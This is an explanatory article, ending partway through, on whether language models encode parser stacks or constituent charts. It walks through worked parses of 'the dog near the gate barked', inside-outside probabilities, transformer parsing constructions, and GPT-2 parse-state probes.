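# Probing language models for incremental parser states and for constituent spans

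## Parse trees, parser stacks, charts and probes

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words from their context. For every word it processes, it computes a series of vectors, and nobody specifies in advance what those vectors should contain. To find out what they contain, researchers train a small supervised model, called a probe, to predict a known property of the text from the vectors alone. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the vectors carry information about that property. In syntactic probing, the property is how words group into phrases and depend on one another.

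Parsers, the programs that recover this structure from a string of words, mostly keep either a stack or a chart. A stack is a pile of pieces that the parser adds to and removes from at the top as it reads left to right. A chart is a table with one cell for every stretch of adjacent words. Ordinary language models are not explicitly trained to keep either. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026) point out in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* that such models learn only to predict the next word from the previous ones, so any syntax inside them is implicit and hard to inspect.

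### One sentence, two trees

Take the sentence "the dog near the gate barked" and number its words 1 to 6. A constituent is a group of adjacent words that forms one phrase. Its label and the positions of its first and last words identify it, so NP[1,2] is the noun phrase "the dog". The sentence has six constituents, which nest to form a constituency tree:

```
S[1,6]
├── NP[1,5]
│   ├── NP[1,2]      the dog
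│   └── PP[3,5]
│       ├── near
│       └── NP[4,5]  the gate
└── VP[6,6]          barked
```

S stands for sentence, PP for prepositional phrase and VP for verb phrase. The tree omits part-of-speech tags such as "noun", which would add a label above every word. A context-free grammar generates such trees from rewrite rules. Here the rules are S → NP VP, NP → NP PP, NP → Det N and PP → P NP, plus rules that introduce the words. Det stands for a determiner such as "the", N for a noun and P for a preposition.

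A dependency tree has no phrase nodes. It links each word directly to its head, the word that it modifies or completes:

```
barked
└── dog
    ├── the
    └── near
        └── gate
            └── the
```

Noji (2016) notes in *Left-corner Methods for Syntactic Modeling with Universal Structural Constraints* that linguists disagree about some heads, especially around function words. Many current treebanks (collections of parsed sentences) would attach "gate" directly to "dog" and put "near" below "gate". A dependency tree preserves phrases in a weaker form, with each head and everything below it making a constituent. When "near" is the head, it and its descendants form PP[3,5], and "dog" and its descendants form NP[1,5]. But no word's subtree covers exactly NP[1,2] ("the dog") or VP[6,6], so those phrases are lost.

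### Three parser memories

When a left-to-right parser has read only "the dog near the", the contents of its memory depend on when it commits to each phrase.

A bottom-up shift-reduce parser commits to a phrase only after all of the phrase's parts are on the stack. Its SHIFT action puts the next word on the stack, and its REDUCE action replaces the top few items with a phrase that contains them. For example, it shifts "the" and "dog", reduces them to an NP, then shifts "near" and "the", which leaves NP, "near" and "the" on the stack. Nothing on the stack marks where the next phrase begins. *A generalized transition framework for identifying reduction domains in non-binary constituency parsing* (Park, Huang and Jo, 2026) describes a version in which each REDUCE action therefore has to specify both the new label and the number of items to combine.

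A top-down parser opens a phrase before reading any of its words and closes it after the last one. *Effective Inference for Generative Neural Parsing* (Stern, Fried and Klein, 2017) writes such action sequences as bracketed strings, so the prefix "the dog near the" becomes "(S (NP (NP the dog NP) (PP near (NP the". Four phrases are open: S, NP, PP and NP. *Recurrent Neural Network Grammars* (Dyer, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2016) calls these open nonterminals. Each stays on the stack, with its finished children above it, until a closing action (REDUCE in that system) replaces it and its children with a completed phrase. Besides the four open nonterminals, the stack contains the finished NP "the dog" and the words "near" and "the".

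The left-corner parser sits in between. It predicts a phrase once the phrase's first child, its left corner, is complete. Its memory consists of fragments such as NP/N, meaning a noun phrase that still lacks a noun. On the example it runs as follows:

1. "The" can begin a noun phrase, which gives NP/N.
2. "Dog" supplies the noun. The finished NP is the first child of a larger NP, which gives NP/PP.
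3. "Near" begins the missing PP. The parser attaches it at once, and what is missing is now the noun phrase inside the PP: NP/NP.
4. "The" begins that noun phrase, and the parser attaches it too: NP/N.

One item remains, an NP still lacking a noun. The parser held the same item after the first word, so its state is the same after "the" and after "the dog near the". The bottom-up and top-down stacks differ between those two points.

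| Word just read | Bottom-up stack | Top-down open phrases | Left-corner memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | the | S, NP, NP | NP/N |
| dog | the, dog | S, NP, NP | NP/PP |
| near | NP, near | S, NP, PP | NP/NP |
| the | NP, near, the | S, NP, PP, NP | NP/N |
| gate | NP, near, the, gate | S, NP, PP, NP | S/VP |
| barked | NP, barked | S, VP | S |

The first two memory columns show what the parser holds just after it takes in the word, before it builds or closes anything. The left-corner column shows what the parser holds after it has made its prediction or attachment.

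The number of fragments in memory depends on when the parser attaches phrases. A left-corner parser that waited for each phrase to be complete before attaching it would hold three fragments at the same point: NP/PP, PP/NP and NP/N. The eager parser also has two versions. Noji contrasts the one above with an older formulation that starts from S as its goal, and under that formulation's rules the prefix leaves two items in memory. The term "left-corner" therefore doesn't fully specify what a researcher should look for.

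These parsers all end with the same tree. *Language-specific neural dynamics extend syntax into the time domain* (Coopmans, de Hoop and colleagues, 2025) lists six structure-building steps for "the boy sleeps" under each strategy. The top-down parser takes three steps before "the", one before "boy" and two before "sleeps". The bottom-up parser takes one, two and three steps after the same words, and the left-corner parser takes two after each. The strategies differ only in their mid-sentence states, so a finished parse can't show which one produced it.

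The top-down parser has to choose a structure before it reads a word, and it opens two NPs, though "the dog barked" would have needed only one. Abney and Johnson (1991), in *Memory Requirements and Local Ambiguities of Parsing Strategies*, call such points local ambiguities and stress that they depend on the parser rather than the grammar, since a bottom-up parser can postpone the choice. But in "the girl fed the lamb", the girl may be feeding the lamb or (as in "the girl who was fed the lamb") receiving it, and a bottom-up parser would build the same partial parses for both readings until a later word showed which was right. Timkey and colleagues left bottom-up parsers out of their experiments for this reason.

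So a prefix may have several live parses, each with its own stack. The exact probability of the next word averages over all of them:

P(next word | prefix) = Σₛ P(next word | s, prefix) · P(s | prefix)

where s runs over the partial parses of the prefix. No practical parser can sum over them all, and Timkey and colleagues approximated the sum with between 1 and 1,000 parses at each word. A good next-word predictor thus has some reason to track more than one analysis, which complicates any search for "the" stack.

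### Why centre embedding costs memory

Left-branching structures grow at their front edge, as in "Kim's brother's friend's car", and right-branching ones at their back edge, as in "big pretty blue flowers". Course notes from Ohio State University use these phrases to show that a left-corner parser needs only one fragment for either kind. In left-branching structures, each finished phrase is the first child of a larger phrase, so the parser replaces one item with another. In right-branching structures, each new phrase fills the gap at the end of the current fragment, so only the symbol after the slash changes.

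Centre embedding puts a phrase of several words in the middle of another, as in "the dog the cat chased barked" and "the dog near the gate barked". In the first sentence, after "the dog", a left-corner parser holds a noun phrase that lacks a relative clause. The next word, "the", starts the clause's first child, "the cat". The parser recognises a phrase only when its first child is complete, so it has no clause to attach yet and must store the unfinished "the …" as a second item. After the next word, "cat", the first child is complete, so the parser recognises the clause and merges the two items. It needs no second item for "near the gate", because the first child of that prepositional phrase is the single word "near", or for "I chased" in "the dog I chased barked", where the first child is "I".

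Each further level of embedding adds an item to the parser's stack. Jin, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Grammar Induction with Depth-bounded PCFG*, count three fragments just before "man" in "the cart the horse the man bought pulled broke". For the eager parser traced above, Noji proves that the degree of centre embedding in a tree equals the parser's greatest stack depth minus one, with depth measured after a prediction or attachment.

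Abney and Johnson worked out the memory that each strategy needs on binary trees with n words. They count a different thing, tree nodes whose parent or child is still missing, so their figures do not match the stack sizes above, but the pattern of growth is what counts:

| Strategy | Left-branching | Right-branching | Centre-embedded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | 3 | n + 1 | about n/2 + 2 |
| Top-down | n | 2 | about n/2 + 1 |
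| Left-corner, eager attachment | 2 | 3 | about n/2 + 1 |

People also find multiple centre embedding hard and left- and right-branching sentences easy, which is why psycholinguists took an interest in left-corner parsing. Resnik (1992), in *Left-Corner Parsing and Psychological Plausibility*, accepted that left-corner parsing fits this pattern, but attributed the fit more to how the parser joins fragments than to how it predicts. Without eager attachment (Resnik's term is composition), a left-corner parser's memory grows on right-branching sentences, just as a bottom-up parser's does.

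Deep stacks are rare in real text. Manning and Carpenter (1997), in *Probabilistic Parsing Using Left Corner Language Models*, counted the items on the stack at each step of a left-corner parser with composition, run on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of hand-parsed English. About 98% of steps began with four items or fewer, and none with more than eight. This makes probing harder, because ordinary sentences supply few examples of the deep states on which the parsing strategies differ most.

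### The chart

A chart parser has no stack. It considers every span of adjacent words, and a sentence of n words has n(n+1)/2 of them. Six words give 21 cells, of which six hold true constituents:

| First word ↓ / last word → | 1 the | 2 dog | 3 near | 4 the | 5 gate | 6 barked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 the | · | NP | · | · | NP | S |
| 2 dog | | · | · | · | · | · |
| 3 near | | | · | · | PP | · |
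| 4 the | | | | · | NP | · |
| 5 gate | | | | | · | · |
| 6 barked | | | | | | VP |

The parser starts with the six single words, moves on to the five two-word spans, and works up to the full sentence. For each longer span it tries every place to cut the span in two. Both halves are shorter, so their scores are already in the table. In the scheme of Stern, Andreas and Klein (2017), in *A Minimal Span-Based Neural Constituency Parser*, rewritten for word positions, the best score for words i to j is

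best(i, j) = max over labels ℓ of label(i, j, ℓ) + max over cuts k of [span(i, k) + span(k+1, j) + best(i, k) + best(k+1, j)]

Here label(i, j, ℓ) scores the label ℓ for the span from i to j, and span(i, k) scores how well words i to k form a unit. The phrase "near the gate" can be cut in two places, giving "near | the gate" or "near the | gate". With sensible scores, the first cut scores higher because "the gate" is a phrase and "near the" is not. Words 1 to 5 have four possible cuts, and the best one joins NP[1,2] to PP[3,5]. Across the whole sentence, the parser scores 35 cuts, and this number grows with the cube of sentence length. When the cell for [1,6] is full, the parser follows the best cuts back down and reads off the tree.

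Unlike a single parser stack, a chart holds entries for spans that are not in the final tree. With a probabilistic grammar, the inside-outside algorithm can use the chart to compute the probability of every labelled span.

### Hidden states and probes

Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a sequence of layers. A model first turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector. Every layer then updates each token's vector with information from other tokens. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state. The smallest version of GPT-2, for instance, has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers.

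An autoregressive model such as GPT-2 predicts the next token, and its state at a word cannot depend on later words. At the second "the", it has the same input as a left-to-right parser that has processed "the dog near the". Its state cannot encode that words 1 to 5 form a noun phrase, because word 5 has not yet been processed. At most, it can encode an expectation that such a phrase is under way. A masked model such as BERT predicts hidden words from the context on both sides, so its state at word 4 may already reflect "gate" and "barked". A probe that recovers the four-word stack from BERT's states for the full sentence may therefore be relying on words that a left-to-right parser would not yet have processed.

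To build a probe, a researcher runs parsed sentences through the language model, saves the hidden states from one layer and pairs them with labels computed from the parses. To test for a top-down parser's memory, the label could be the number of open phrases after each word, which for the example sentence is 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 2. A linear probe maps a hidden state h to a probability for each possible label:

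p(label | h) = softmax(Wh + b)

The softmax function turns a list of scores into probabilities that sum to one. Training adjusts only the matrix W and the vector b, to make the correct labels more probable; the language model stays frozen. The researcher then reports accuracy on sentences not used in training. The labels the probe learns to predict depend on which parser the researcher chooses. For the same hidden states, counting items on the bottom-up stack instead gives the labels 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 2, and the left-corner count is 1 throughout.

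A probe for constituents takes a span as input, typically represented by the hidden states of its first and last words, joined end to end. The states for "near" and "gate" are labelled PP, and those for "dog" and "the" (word 4) are labelled "none". In the example, 15 of the 21 spans are not constituents, so a probe that always predicted "none" would score 71%, which is why raw accuracy means little without a baseline.

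The probe may also learn to do the parsing itself, from hidden states that encode little more than which words are present. Keeping the probe linear limits this. Researchers can also check for it with a control task, training the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels (for example, one fixed random label per word type). The probe's selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. High selectivity suggests that the score reflects structure in the hidden states and not just the probe's capacity to memorise.

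These tools can be used to test whether a model's hidden states encode the stack of a parser partway through the sentence or the labelled spans of a chart, if either. High probe accuracy alone is not enough to tell which, because the stack and the chart come from the same tree and overlap heavily. For example, NP[1,2] is both an item on the bottom-up stack after four words and an entry in the chart. Even if a stack can be decoded, the model may not be running a parser. Coopmans and colleagues were similarly cautious when they compared parser step counts with brain recordings from people listening to Dutch stories. The top-down counts fitted best, but the researchers concluded only that comprehension involves predicting structure early, not that the brain builds its trees from the top down.

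## What a stack and a chart would each leave inside a model

Every phrase that a top-down parser has open is also an entry in the chart. A phrase [a,b] is open at the boundary between words i and i+1 exactly when it contains both words, meaning a ≤ i and b ≥ i+1. The boundary here is the point after the parser has closed every phrase that ends at word i and before it opens any that starts at word i+1. In "the dog near the gate barked", the open phrases on the top-down stack after word 4 are the four constituents that contain both words 4 and 5: S[1,6], NP[1,5], PP[3,5] and NP[4,5].

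At the sentence's five boundaries, the number of open phrases is 3, 2, 3, 4 and 1. Some counts in the previous section are higher because they come before the parser closes anything. The phrases that cross a boundary nest inside one another, so their sizes give their order on the stack. The smallest constituent containing the two words on either side of the boundary is their lowest common ancestor, and its depth in the tree equals the number of open phrases. A probe that predicts this depth is therefore both a span probe and a stack-depth probe. Every constituent of two or more words crosses at least one boundary, so the open phrases at all the boundaries together determine the whole tree, except for one-word phrases such as VP[6,6].

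Unlike the finished chart, the stack doesn't contain the end points of unfinished constituents. After word 4, the parser has an NP that began at word 4, but its memory doesn't determine where that NP will end. This difference is easy to miss because researchers usually take their labels from finished trees, which include the end points.

### Five ways to tell them apart

The simplest version of each parser would leave different traces:

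| | One stack | Chart for the whole sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Everything at the current word | Each entry at the ends of its span |
| Inside of a closed phrase | Discarded | Kept |
| Rival analyses | One analysis, held outright | All of them, with probabilities |
| Order across layers | Unrelated to span length | Short spans before long ones |
| Words to the right | Not needed | Needed for span probabilities |

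None of these differences holds for every kind of stack and chart. A parser can keep a beam, which is a set of weighted stacks, or fill a chart from left to right, as Earley's 1970 algorithm does.

A stack and a chart would leave information in different places. After "the dog near the", a stack probe should find S, NP, PP and NP in the hidden state at word 4 alone. If a chart keeps its entries at span ends, the state at word 4 need not encode S[1,6] or NP[1,5], and a probe for NP[1,5] would need the states at words 1 and 5. Earley's chart spreads the stack's contents across several positions. At word 4 it has a single unfinished item, an NP that began there and still lacks a noun. The unfinished PP is at word 3, where the parser paused it to look for an NP. The larger NP is at word 2, and S is at the start of the sentence. A beam poses the opposite problem for a probe, because several stacks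 share one vector at the current word.

Closed phrases give a one-sided test. Once the parser has read "gate" and closed the three phrases that end there, a bare stack holds an open S and a finished NP, and PP[3,5] is gone. A probe has to look for the PP in the state at "barked", because the states at "near" and "gate" may encode it from when it was still open, and an autoregressive transformer never overwrites the states of earlier words. Finding PP[3,5] at "barked" would count against a bare stack or a beam of them. It would not rule out a parser like that of Dyer, Kuncoro and colleagues, which combines a phrase's children into one vector that may preserve some of their structure. Failing to find it would not rule out a chart, since Earley's parser stores finished phrases at the words where they end.

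Graded weights look more promising for distinguishing a stack from a chart. *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) uses "I saw him with the binoculars" as an example of an ambiguity that the sentence alone can't resolve. A single stack holds one of the two readings, while a chart assigns probabilities to the competing spans. But a beam of stacks can also produce a graded score for a phrase, by summing the weights of all the stacks that contain it. The number of stacks this requires grows quickly as ambiguities multiply, and ten independent two-way choices need 1,024. Even the small artificial grammar in Parley's experiments, with three levels of rules, allows 1,872 tree shapes. An uncertain probe also gives graded outputs even if the model holds a single parse, so the outputs are evidence for a chart only if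 they match the grammar's own probabilities on ambiguous sentences.

A bottom-up chart parser builds short spans before long ones, so if each layer does one round of this work, long spans become decodable in later layers than short ones. A stack changes word by word. If each change took a layer, the stack at later words would become decodable in later layers, whatever the length of their phrases. The same would be true of a beam, and also of Earley's chart, because its entries at each word depend on its entries at earlier words.

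That leaves right context. The probability of a span given the full sentence depends on the words on both sides, which might seem to rule out charts in autoregressive models. It doesn't. Pasti, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Parsing is Just Parsing*, show how to turn any context-free grammar into one that generates exactly the beginnings of its sentences. For each rule A → B C, they add two more:

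A′ → B′  and  A′ → B C′

Here A′ covers the visible part of an A that may continue past the end of the prefix. In A′ → B′ the prefix stops inside B, and the unseen C contributes a factor of 1 because the probabilities of its possible expansions sum to 1. With these rules, any ordinary chart parser can parse a prefix. Dividing the probability of a prefix by that of the prefix one word shorter gives the probability of the newest word. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) calculates this with an adaptation of Earley's algorithm.

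With these rules, the chart for "the dog near the" contains S′[1,4], NP′[1,4], PP′[3,4] and NP′[4,4]. These are the same four open phrases, and all four spans end at the current word. If a model built this chart and stored each entry at the last word of its span, a probe on word 4 alone would recover the whole stack, and the location test would wrongly indicate a stack.

In a masked model, a state that reflects later words is evidence against a strict left-to-right stack. It isn't specific evidence for a chart, because any computation in such a model can use the words both before and after a given position.

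### Inside and outside probabilities

The inside-outside algorithm computes a chart's probabilities in two passes. The inside probability α(A, i, j) is the probability that label A produces exactly words i to j. For single words it comes straight from the grammar: α(A, i, i) = P(A → wᵢ). For longer spans, the algorithm sums over rules and cuts:

α(A, i, j) = Σ over rules A → B C, Σ over k from i to j−1 of P(A → B C) · α(B, i, k) · α(C, k+1, j)

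This is the chart formula from the previous section, except that it sums probabilities instead of taking the best score. Only one split of "near the gate" fits the grammar, and it gives P(PP → P NP) · α(P, 3, 3) · α(NP, 4, 5).

The outside probability β(A, i, j) is the probability of everything around the span, with an A filling the gap. The pass starts from the whole sentence of n words, with β(S, 1, n) = 1 and 0 for every other label, and works down to single words. A span can be the right or the left child of its parent, so there are two terms:

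β(A, i, j) = Σ over rules B → C A, Σ over k from 1 to i−1 of P(B → C A) · α(C, k, i−1) · β(B, k, j)
 + Σ over rules B → A C, Σ over k from j+1 to n of P(B → A C) · α(C, j+1, k) · β(B, i, k)

PP[3,5], for instance, is the right child of NP[1,5], so its outside probability is P(NP → NP PP) · α(NP, 1, 2) · β(NP, 1, 5). Multiplying inside by outside and dividing by the probability of the sentence gives the span marginal, the probability that the span bears the label given all the words:

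μ(A, i, j) = α(A, i, j) · β(A, i, j) / α(S, 1, n)

Goodman (1998), in *Parsing Inside-Out*, works through "Stuart loves his thesis", where "loves" could be a verb or a noun. Suppose one verb in 10 is "loves" and one noun in 100 is, and that "Stuart … his thesis" has probability 0.001 with a verb in the gap and 0.0001 with a noun. Multiplying the two probabilities for each analysis gives 0.0001 for the verb and 0.000001 for the noun, so "loves" is a verb with probability of about 0.99. The noun analysis stays in the chart at about 0.01.

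### A chart built into a transformer

Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) prove in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* that a transformer could run this algorithm, by choosing the weights by hand. Their construction relies on attention, the operation that moves information between tokens. Each attention head in a layer computes a score for every pair of tokens, and the score sets how much information one token receives from the other.

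Each word's initial vector contains its inside probabilities as a one-word span. In layer l, the token at position i attends only to the token at position i + l. The token at i already holds the inside probabilities of shorter spans that start there, and the token at i + l holds those of shorter spans that end there. The attention score multiplies the matching pairs, weights them by the rule probabilities and adds them up, which is the inside formula. The result is the inside probability of the (l + 1)-word span from i to i + l, and the tokens at both ends store it.

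If the longest sentence has L words, the inside pass finishes in layer L − 1. Layer L sets the outside probability of the full sentence, and the remaining layers work back down to single words, for 2L − 1 layers in all. For the six-word example that means 11:

| Layer | Spans it handles | True constituents among them |
|---|---|---|
| Initial vectors | inside, 1 word | VP[6,6] |
| 1 | inside, 2 words | NP[1,2], NP[4,5] |
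| 2 | inside, 3 words | PP[3,5] |
| 3 | inside, 4 words | none |
| 4 | inside, 5 words | NP[1,5] |
| 5 | inside, 6 words | S[1,6] |
| 6 | outside, 6 words | S[1,6] |
| 7 to 11 | outside, 5 words down to 1 | the rest, in reverse order |

The predictions about span ends and layer order in the table of five tests come from this particular way of running a chart. Other ways would change them.

The exact version would be much larger than BERT. Its more compact form needs one head per grammar label in each layer, or about 1,600 heads per layer for the grammar that Zhao and colleagues learned from the Penn Treebank. For a sentence of 25 words, the treebank's average, it would also need about 50 layers and vectors of 80,000 numbers. BERT has 12 heads per layer, 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers.

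To shrink it, Zhao and colleagues kept only the 20 most common phrase labels and 45 part-of-speech labels. That cut the heads to 20. They then noticed that the probabilities of different phrase labels go up and down together, so 15 weighted combinations could stand in for the 20 separate values. They measured the cost in F1, a score that combines the share of predicted spans that are correct with the share of true spans that the parser finds:

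| Version | F1 averaged over sentences | F1 pooled over all spans |
|---|---|---|
| Full grammar | 78.8 | 75.9 |
| 20 phrase labels, 20 heads | 71.9 | 68.4 |
| 20 phrase labels, 15 heads | 71.3 | 68.2 |
| 20 phrase labels, 10 heads | 65.3 | 61.7 |

Fifteen heads are enough to score above 70% F1 when F1 is averaged over sentences, but not when it is computed over all spans pooled together. A baseline that always branches to the right scores below 40.

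The reduced model has a realistic number of heads but needs 2L + 1 layers, or 51 for a 25-word sentence. Zhao and colleagues don't know how to bring that down to BERT's 12. In the 12-layer models they trained, probe scores for parse trees had nearly levelled off by layer 3 or 4, so those models can't be following the layer-by-layer schedule in the table.

### Optimal for masked words

Zhao and colleagues also give a reason why training might push a model towards this algorithm. Suppose a probabilistic grammar generated the text, and the model has to predict a hidden word at position i. The correct distribution is

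P(w | all other words) = Σ over A of P(A → w) · β(A, i, i) / Σ over B of β(B, i, i)

The outside probability β(A, i, i) is the joint probability of the visible words and a part of speech A in the gap. Dividing it by the sum over all parts of speech gives the probability of A given the visible words. Multiplying that by P(A → w) and summing over A gives the probability that the hidden word is w. In Goodman's example, if only a verb or a noun can fill the gap, the hidden word is "loves" with probability 0.000101 / 0.0011, or about 9%. The inside-outside algorithm is optimal here because no predictor can have a lower expected loss than one that outputs the true distribution.

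BERT's training hides about 15% of the words at once, and the proof extends to this case by treating the mask as an extra word. Every part of speech produces the mask 15% of the time and its usual words, in their original proportions, the other 85%. The masked sentences therefore also follow a grammar, so the same algorithm applies.

A well-trained masked model need not run inside-outside. The theorem is about outputs, and any other method that gives the same probabilities has the same loss. A program that listed every possible tree and added up their probabilities would be just as optimal, though far too slow to be practical. The prediction formula also uses outside probabilities only for single words, so another method might never compute the marginals of longer spans. Besides, no grammar of this kind generates English, and trained models don't reach the minimum loss even on artificial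 text. Zhao and colleagues call the constructions existential, and allow that a trained model might contain the marginals while using a very different mechanism.

They left autoregressive models for future work. Parley covers one case, predicting the last word of a sentence, by treating that word as the masked one. In ordinary next-word prediction the sentence can continue in any way, so the chart has to use prefix probabilities instead. Optimality is even less help here, because an exact prefix chart and the previous section's weighted sum over partial parses, if it leaves nothing out, both give the correct next-word distribution. Training loss alone therefore gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

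### Stacks for nested brackets

The best-known constructions for stack-like processing use strings of brackets, such as "( [ ] { } )". A string is well formed if every opening bracket has a closing partner of the same type and the pairs nest properly. A parser can check this with a stack, adding each opening bracket and removing it when it reaches the closing partner. The size of the stack at any point is the depth, which equals the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones.

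Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, limit nesting depth to D and give two constructions. One uses D + 1 layers to check whether a complete string is well formed. In each layer before the last, every unmatched bracket attends to the nearest unmatched bracket on either side. An opening and a closing bracket of the same type cancel; if the types differ, the token records an error. In "( [ ] { } )", layer 1 cancels the square and curly pairs and layer 2 cancels the round one. The final layer checks that nothing is left over. This network solves a textbook stack problem without a stack at any token. It needs context on both sides, and it matches inner pairs before outer ones, much as a chart would.

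The other construction predicts the next bracket from left to right, and needs only two layers whatever the value of D:

1. In layer 1, each token averages over the prefix, counting +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one. The result is the depth divided by the position, and the layer converts this into a vector that is different for every depth.
2. In layer 2, each token attends to the most recent opening bracket with the same depth as itself. That bracket is the top of the stack.

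The next bracket may then close the bracket on top of the stack, or it may be any opening bracket if the depth is still below the limit D. Each token holds only the depth and the top item. The other items stay at the tokens where they first appeared, and attention can fetch them later. A recurrent network has to carry everything forward in one state, so it needs memory that grows with D.

In a model that worked like the two-layer network, a probe at the current word would find the depth and the innermost open phrase but not the phrases below it, so a researcher who expected to decode the full stack might wrongly conclude that there was none. Small trained models show some signs of this design. Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, found learned attention patterns compatible with a stack-based recogniser. Yao and colleagues point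 out that the second layer often attends almost entirely to the top open bracket, though less regularly at greater depths.

A string of brackets is already a list of parser actions, so only one stack is possible at each point. English is harder because the model has to infer where phrases open and close, and several stacks may be possible at once. A small D may also be too small for English, depending on the parser. Yao and colleagues justify it by noting that centre embedding rarely goes beyond three levels. That limit suits a left-corner stack but not a top-down one, which already holds four open phrases in "the dog near the gate barked".

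### Charts that need fewer layers

A transformer can recognize a sentence without the 2L − 1 layers of the chart construction. *Context-free Recognition with Transformers* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for any context-free grammar, a transformer can decide whether the grammar generates a string of N words by repeating a block of layers a number of times proportional to log N. The algorithm splits a parse tree near its middle into pieces with at most about half the nodes each, then splits those pieces the same way, rather than building up one word at a time. Doubling the sentence length therefore adds only a constant number of repetitions.

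The model needs extra blank tokens after the sentence as working space, and their number grows as N⁶ for a sentence of N words. Ignoring constant factors, a 25-word sentence needs about 244 million blanks. If the grammar gives every sentence at most one parse, N³ blanks are enough (about 15,600 for 25 words), with the number of repetitions proportional to (log N)².

In this version, which needs fewer resources, long spans can be completed before short ones. Each round can chain any number of steps, provided that each step adds a piece that was already complete when the round began. A right-branching phrase of 20 words grows by one word per step, so it's complete after the first round. NP[1,5], "the dog near the gate", joins two phrases of several words each, so it isn't complete until the second round. The chart's entries are also stored on the blank tokens, one for each possible labelled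 span, so a probe on the first and last words of a span could miss the chart.

Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can recognise every context-free language at every length. GPT-2 and BERT have a fixed number of layers and no extra blank tokens, so if they parse, they must rely on approximations or on limits such as bounded nesting.

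## Probes for parser actions and stack contents in pretrained models

The search for parser states in pretrained models began with *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues, 2022). Eisape and colleagues trained probes on the hidden states of the smallest GPT-2 model and the largest, GPT-2 XL (about 1.5 billion parameters), to predict a shift-reduce parser's next action. They concluded that the models learn stack-like representations of syntax. The probes recover a lot of syntax, but the one that parses best relies on a stack outside GPT-2, so its success is weak evidence for a stack inside the model.

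### Arc-standard actions

The parser builds dependency trees with a set of actions called arc-standard. Its stack holds pieces of tree, each represented by its root word. Call the top word s₁ and the one below it s₂. The parser starts with an artificial word, ROOT, on the stack and has three actions:

- GEN generates the next word and puts it on the stack.
- LEFT-ARC makes s₁ the head of s₂ and removes s₂ from the stack.
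- RIGHT-ARC makes s₂ the head of s₁ and removes s₁ from the stack.

On "the dog near the gate barked", ignoring the full stop, it runs as follows:

| Step | Action | New link (head → dependent) | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GEN | | ROOT, the |
| 2 | GEN | | ROOT, the, dog |
| 3 | LEFT-ARC | dog → the | ROOT, dog |
| 4 | GEN | | ROOT, dog, near |
| 5 | GEN | | ROOT, dog, near, the |
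| 6 | GEN | | ROOT, dog, near, the, gate |
| 7 | LEFT-ARC | gate → the | ROOT, dog, near, gate |
| 8 | RIGHT-ARC | near → gate | ROOT, dog, near |
| 9 | RIGHT-ARC | dog → near | ROOT, dog |
| 10 | GEN | | ROOT, dog, barked |
| 11 | LEFT-ARC | barked → dog | ROOT, barked |
| 12 | RIGHT-ARC | ROOT → barked | ROOT |

Each word joins the stack once and gets one head, so n words take 2n actions. Arc-standard works bottom-up. A word leaves the stack when it attaches to its head, so it must collect all its dependents first, which is why "near" stays on the stack from step 4 to step 9.

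Steps 4 and 8 leave the same words on the stack, but the correct next action is GEN after step 4 and RIGHT-ARC after step 8, a difference that matters for the probes.

### Three probes

Eisape and colleagues trained three kinds of probe on the correct action sequences for the Penn Treebank, each based on a different guess about how a model might encode a parser state.

The geometric action probe assumes that a linear map B turns hidden states into points whose distances reflect distances in the tree, and whose lengths reflect depth below the root. If h₁ and h₂ are the hidden states of s₁ and s₂, then

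P(GEN) = σ((‖B(h₁ − h₂)‖ − τ) / β)

P(LEFT-ARC) = (1 − P(GEN)) · σ((‖Bh₂‖ − ‖Bh₁‖) / β)

P(RIGHT-ARC) = (1 − P(GEN)) · σ((‖Bh₁‖ − ‖Bh₂‖) / β)

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, τ is a distance threshold, and β sets how sharply the probabilities change. If the two words are far apart, they probably have no direct link, so the probe favours GEN. If they are close, the shallower word becomes the head. (The paper's printed equations swap the two depths, but its text describes this version.)

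The MLP action probe drops the geometry. It joins the two hidden states end to end and passes them through a three-layer neural network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP):

P(a) ∝ exp(eₐ · MLP([h₁, h₂]) + bₐ)

Here a is one of the three actions, and eₐ and bₐ are learned weights for it. This probe is much more powerful than a linear one. For the small GPT-2, the probe's first layer alone has about 1.2 million weights.

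The no-stack action probe doesn't receive the top two words. A recurrent network reads the actions so far and summarises them in a vector v. The probe uses v to take a weighted average h̃ of the hidden states of all the words so far, then predicts the next action from both:

P(a) ∝ exp(eₐ · MLP([h̃, v]) + bₐ)

To limit computing costs, Eisape and colleagues trained this third probe only on the small GPT-2.

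### From actions to parses

A probe gives probabilities for single actions. To get whole parses, Eisape and colleagues adapted word-synchronous beam search, which Stern, Fried and Klein designed for neural parsers:

1. Start with one parse, whose stack contains only ROOT.
2. Extend each parse with possible arcs until it reaches GEN, and keep its 10 most probable extensions.
3. Pool the extensions of all the parses, up to 100 of them, and keep the best 10.
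4. Add the next word and repeat. After the last word, complete the parses and output the best.

The search compares parses only when they have reached the same word. Otherwise it would compare a parse that still needed three arcs after "gate" with one that had already reached "barked".

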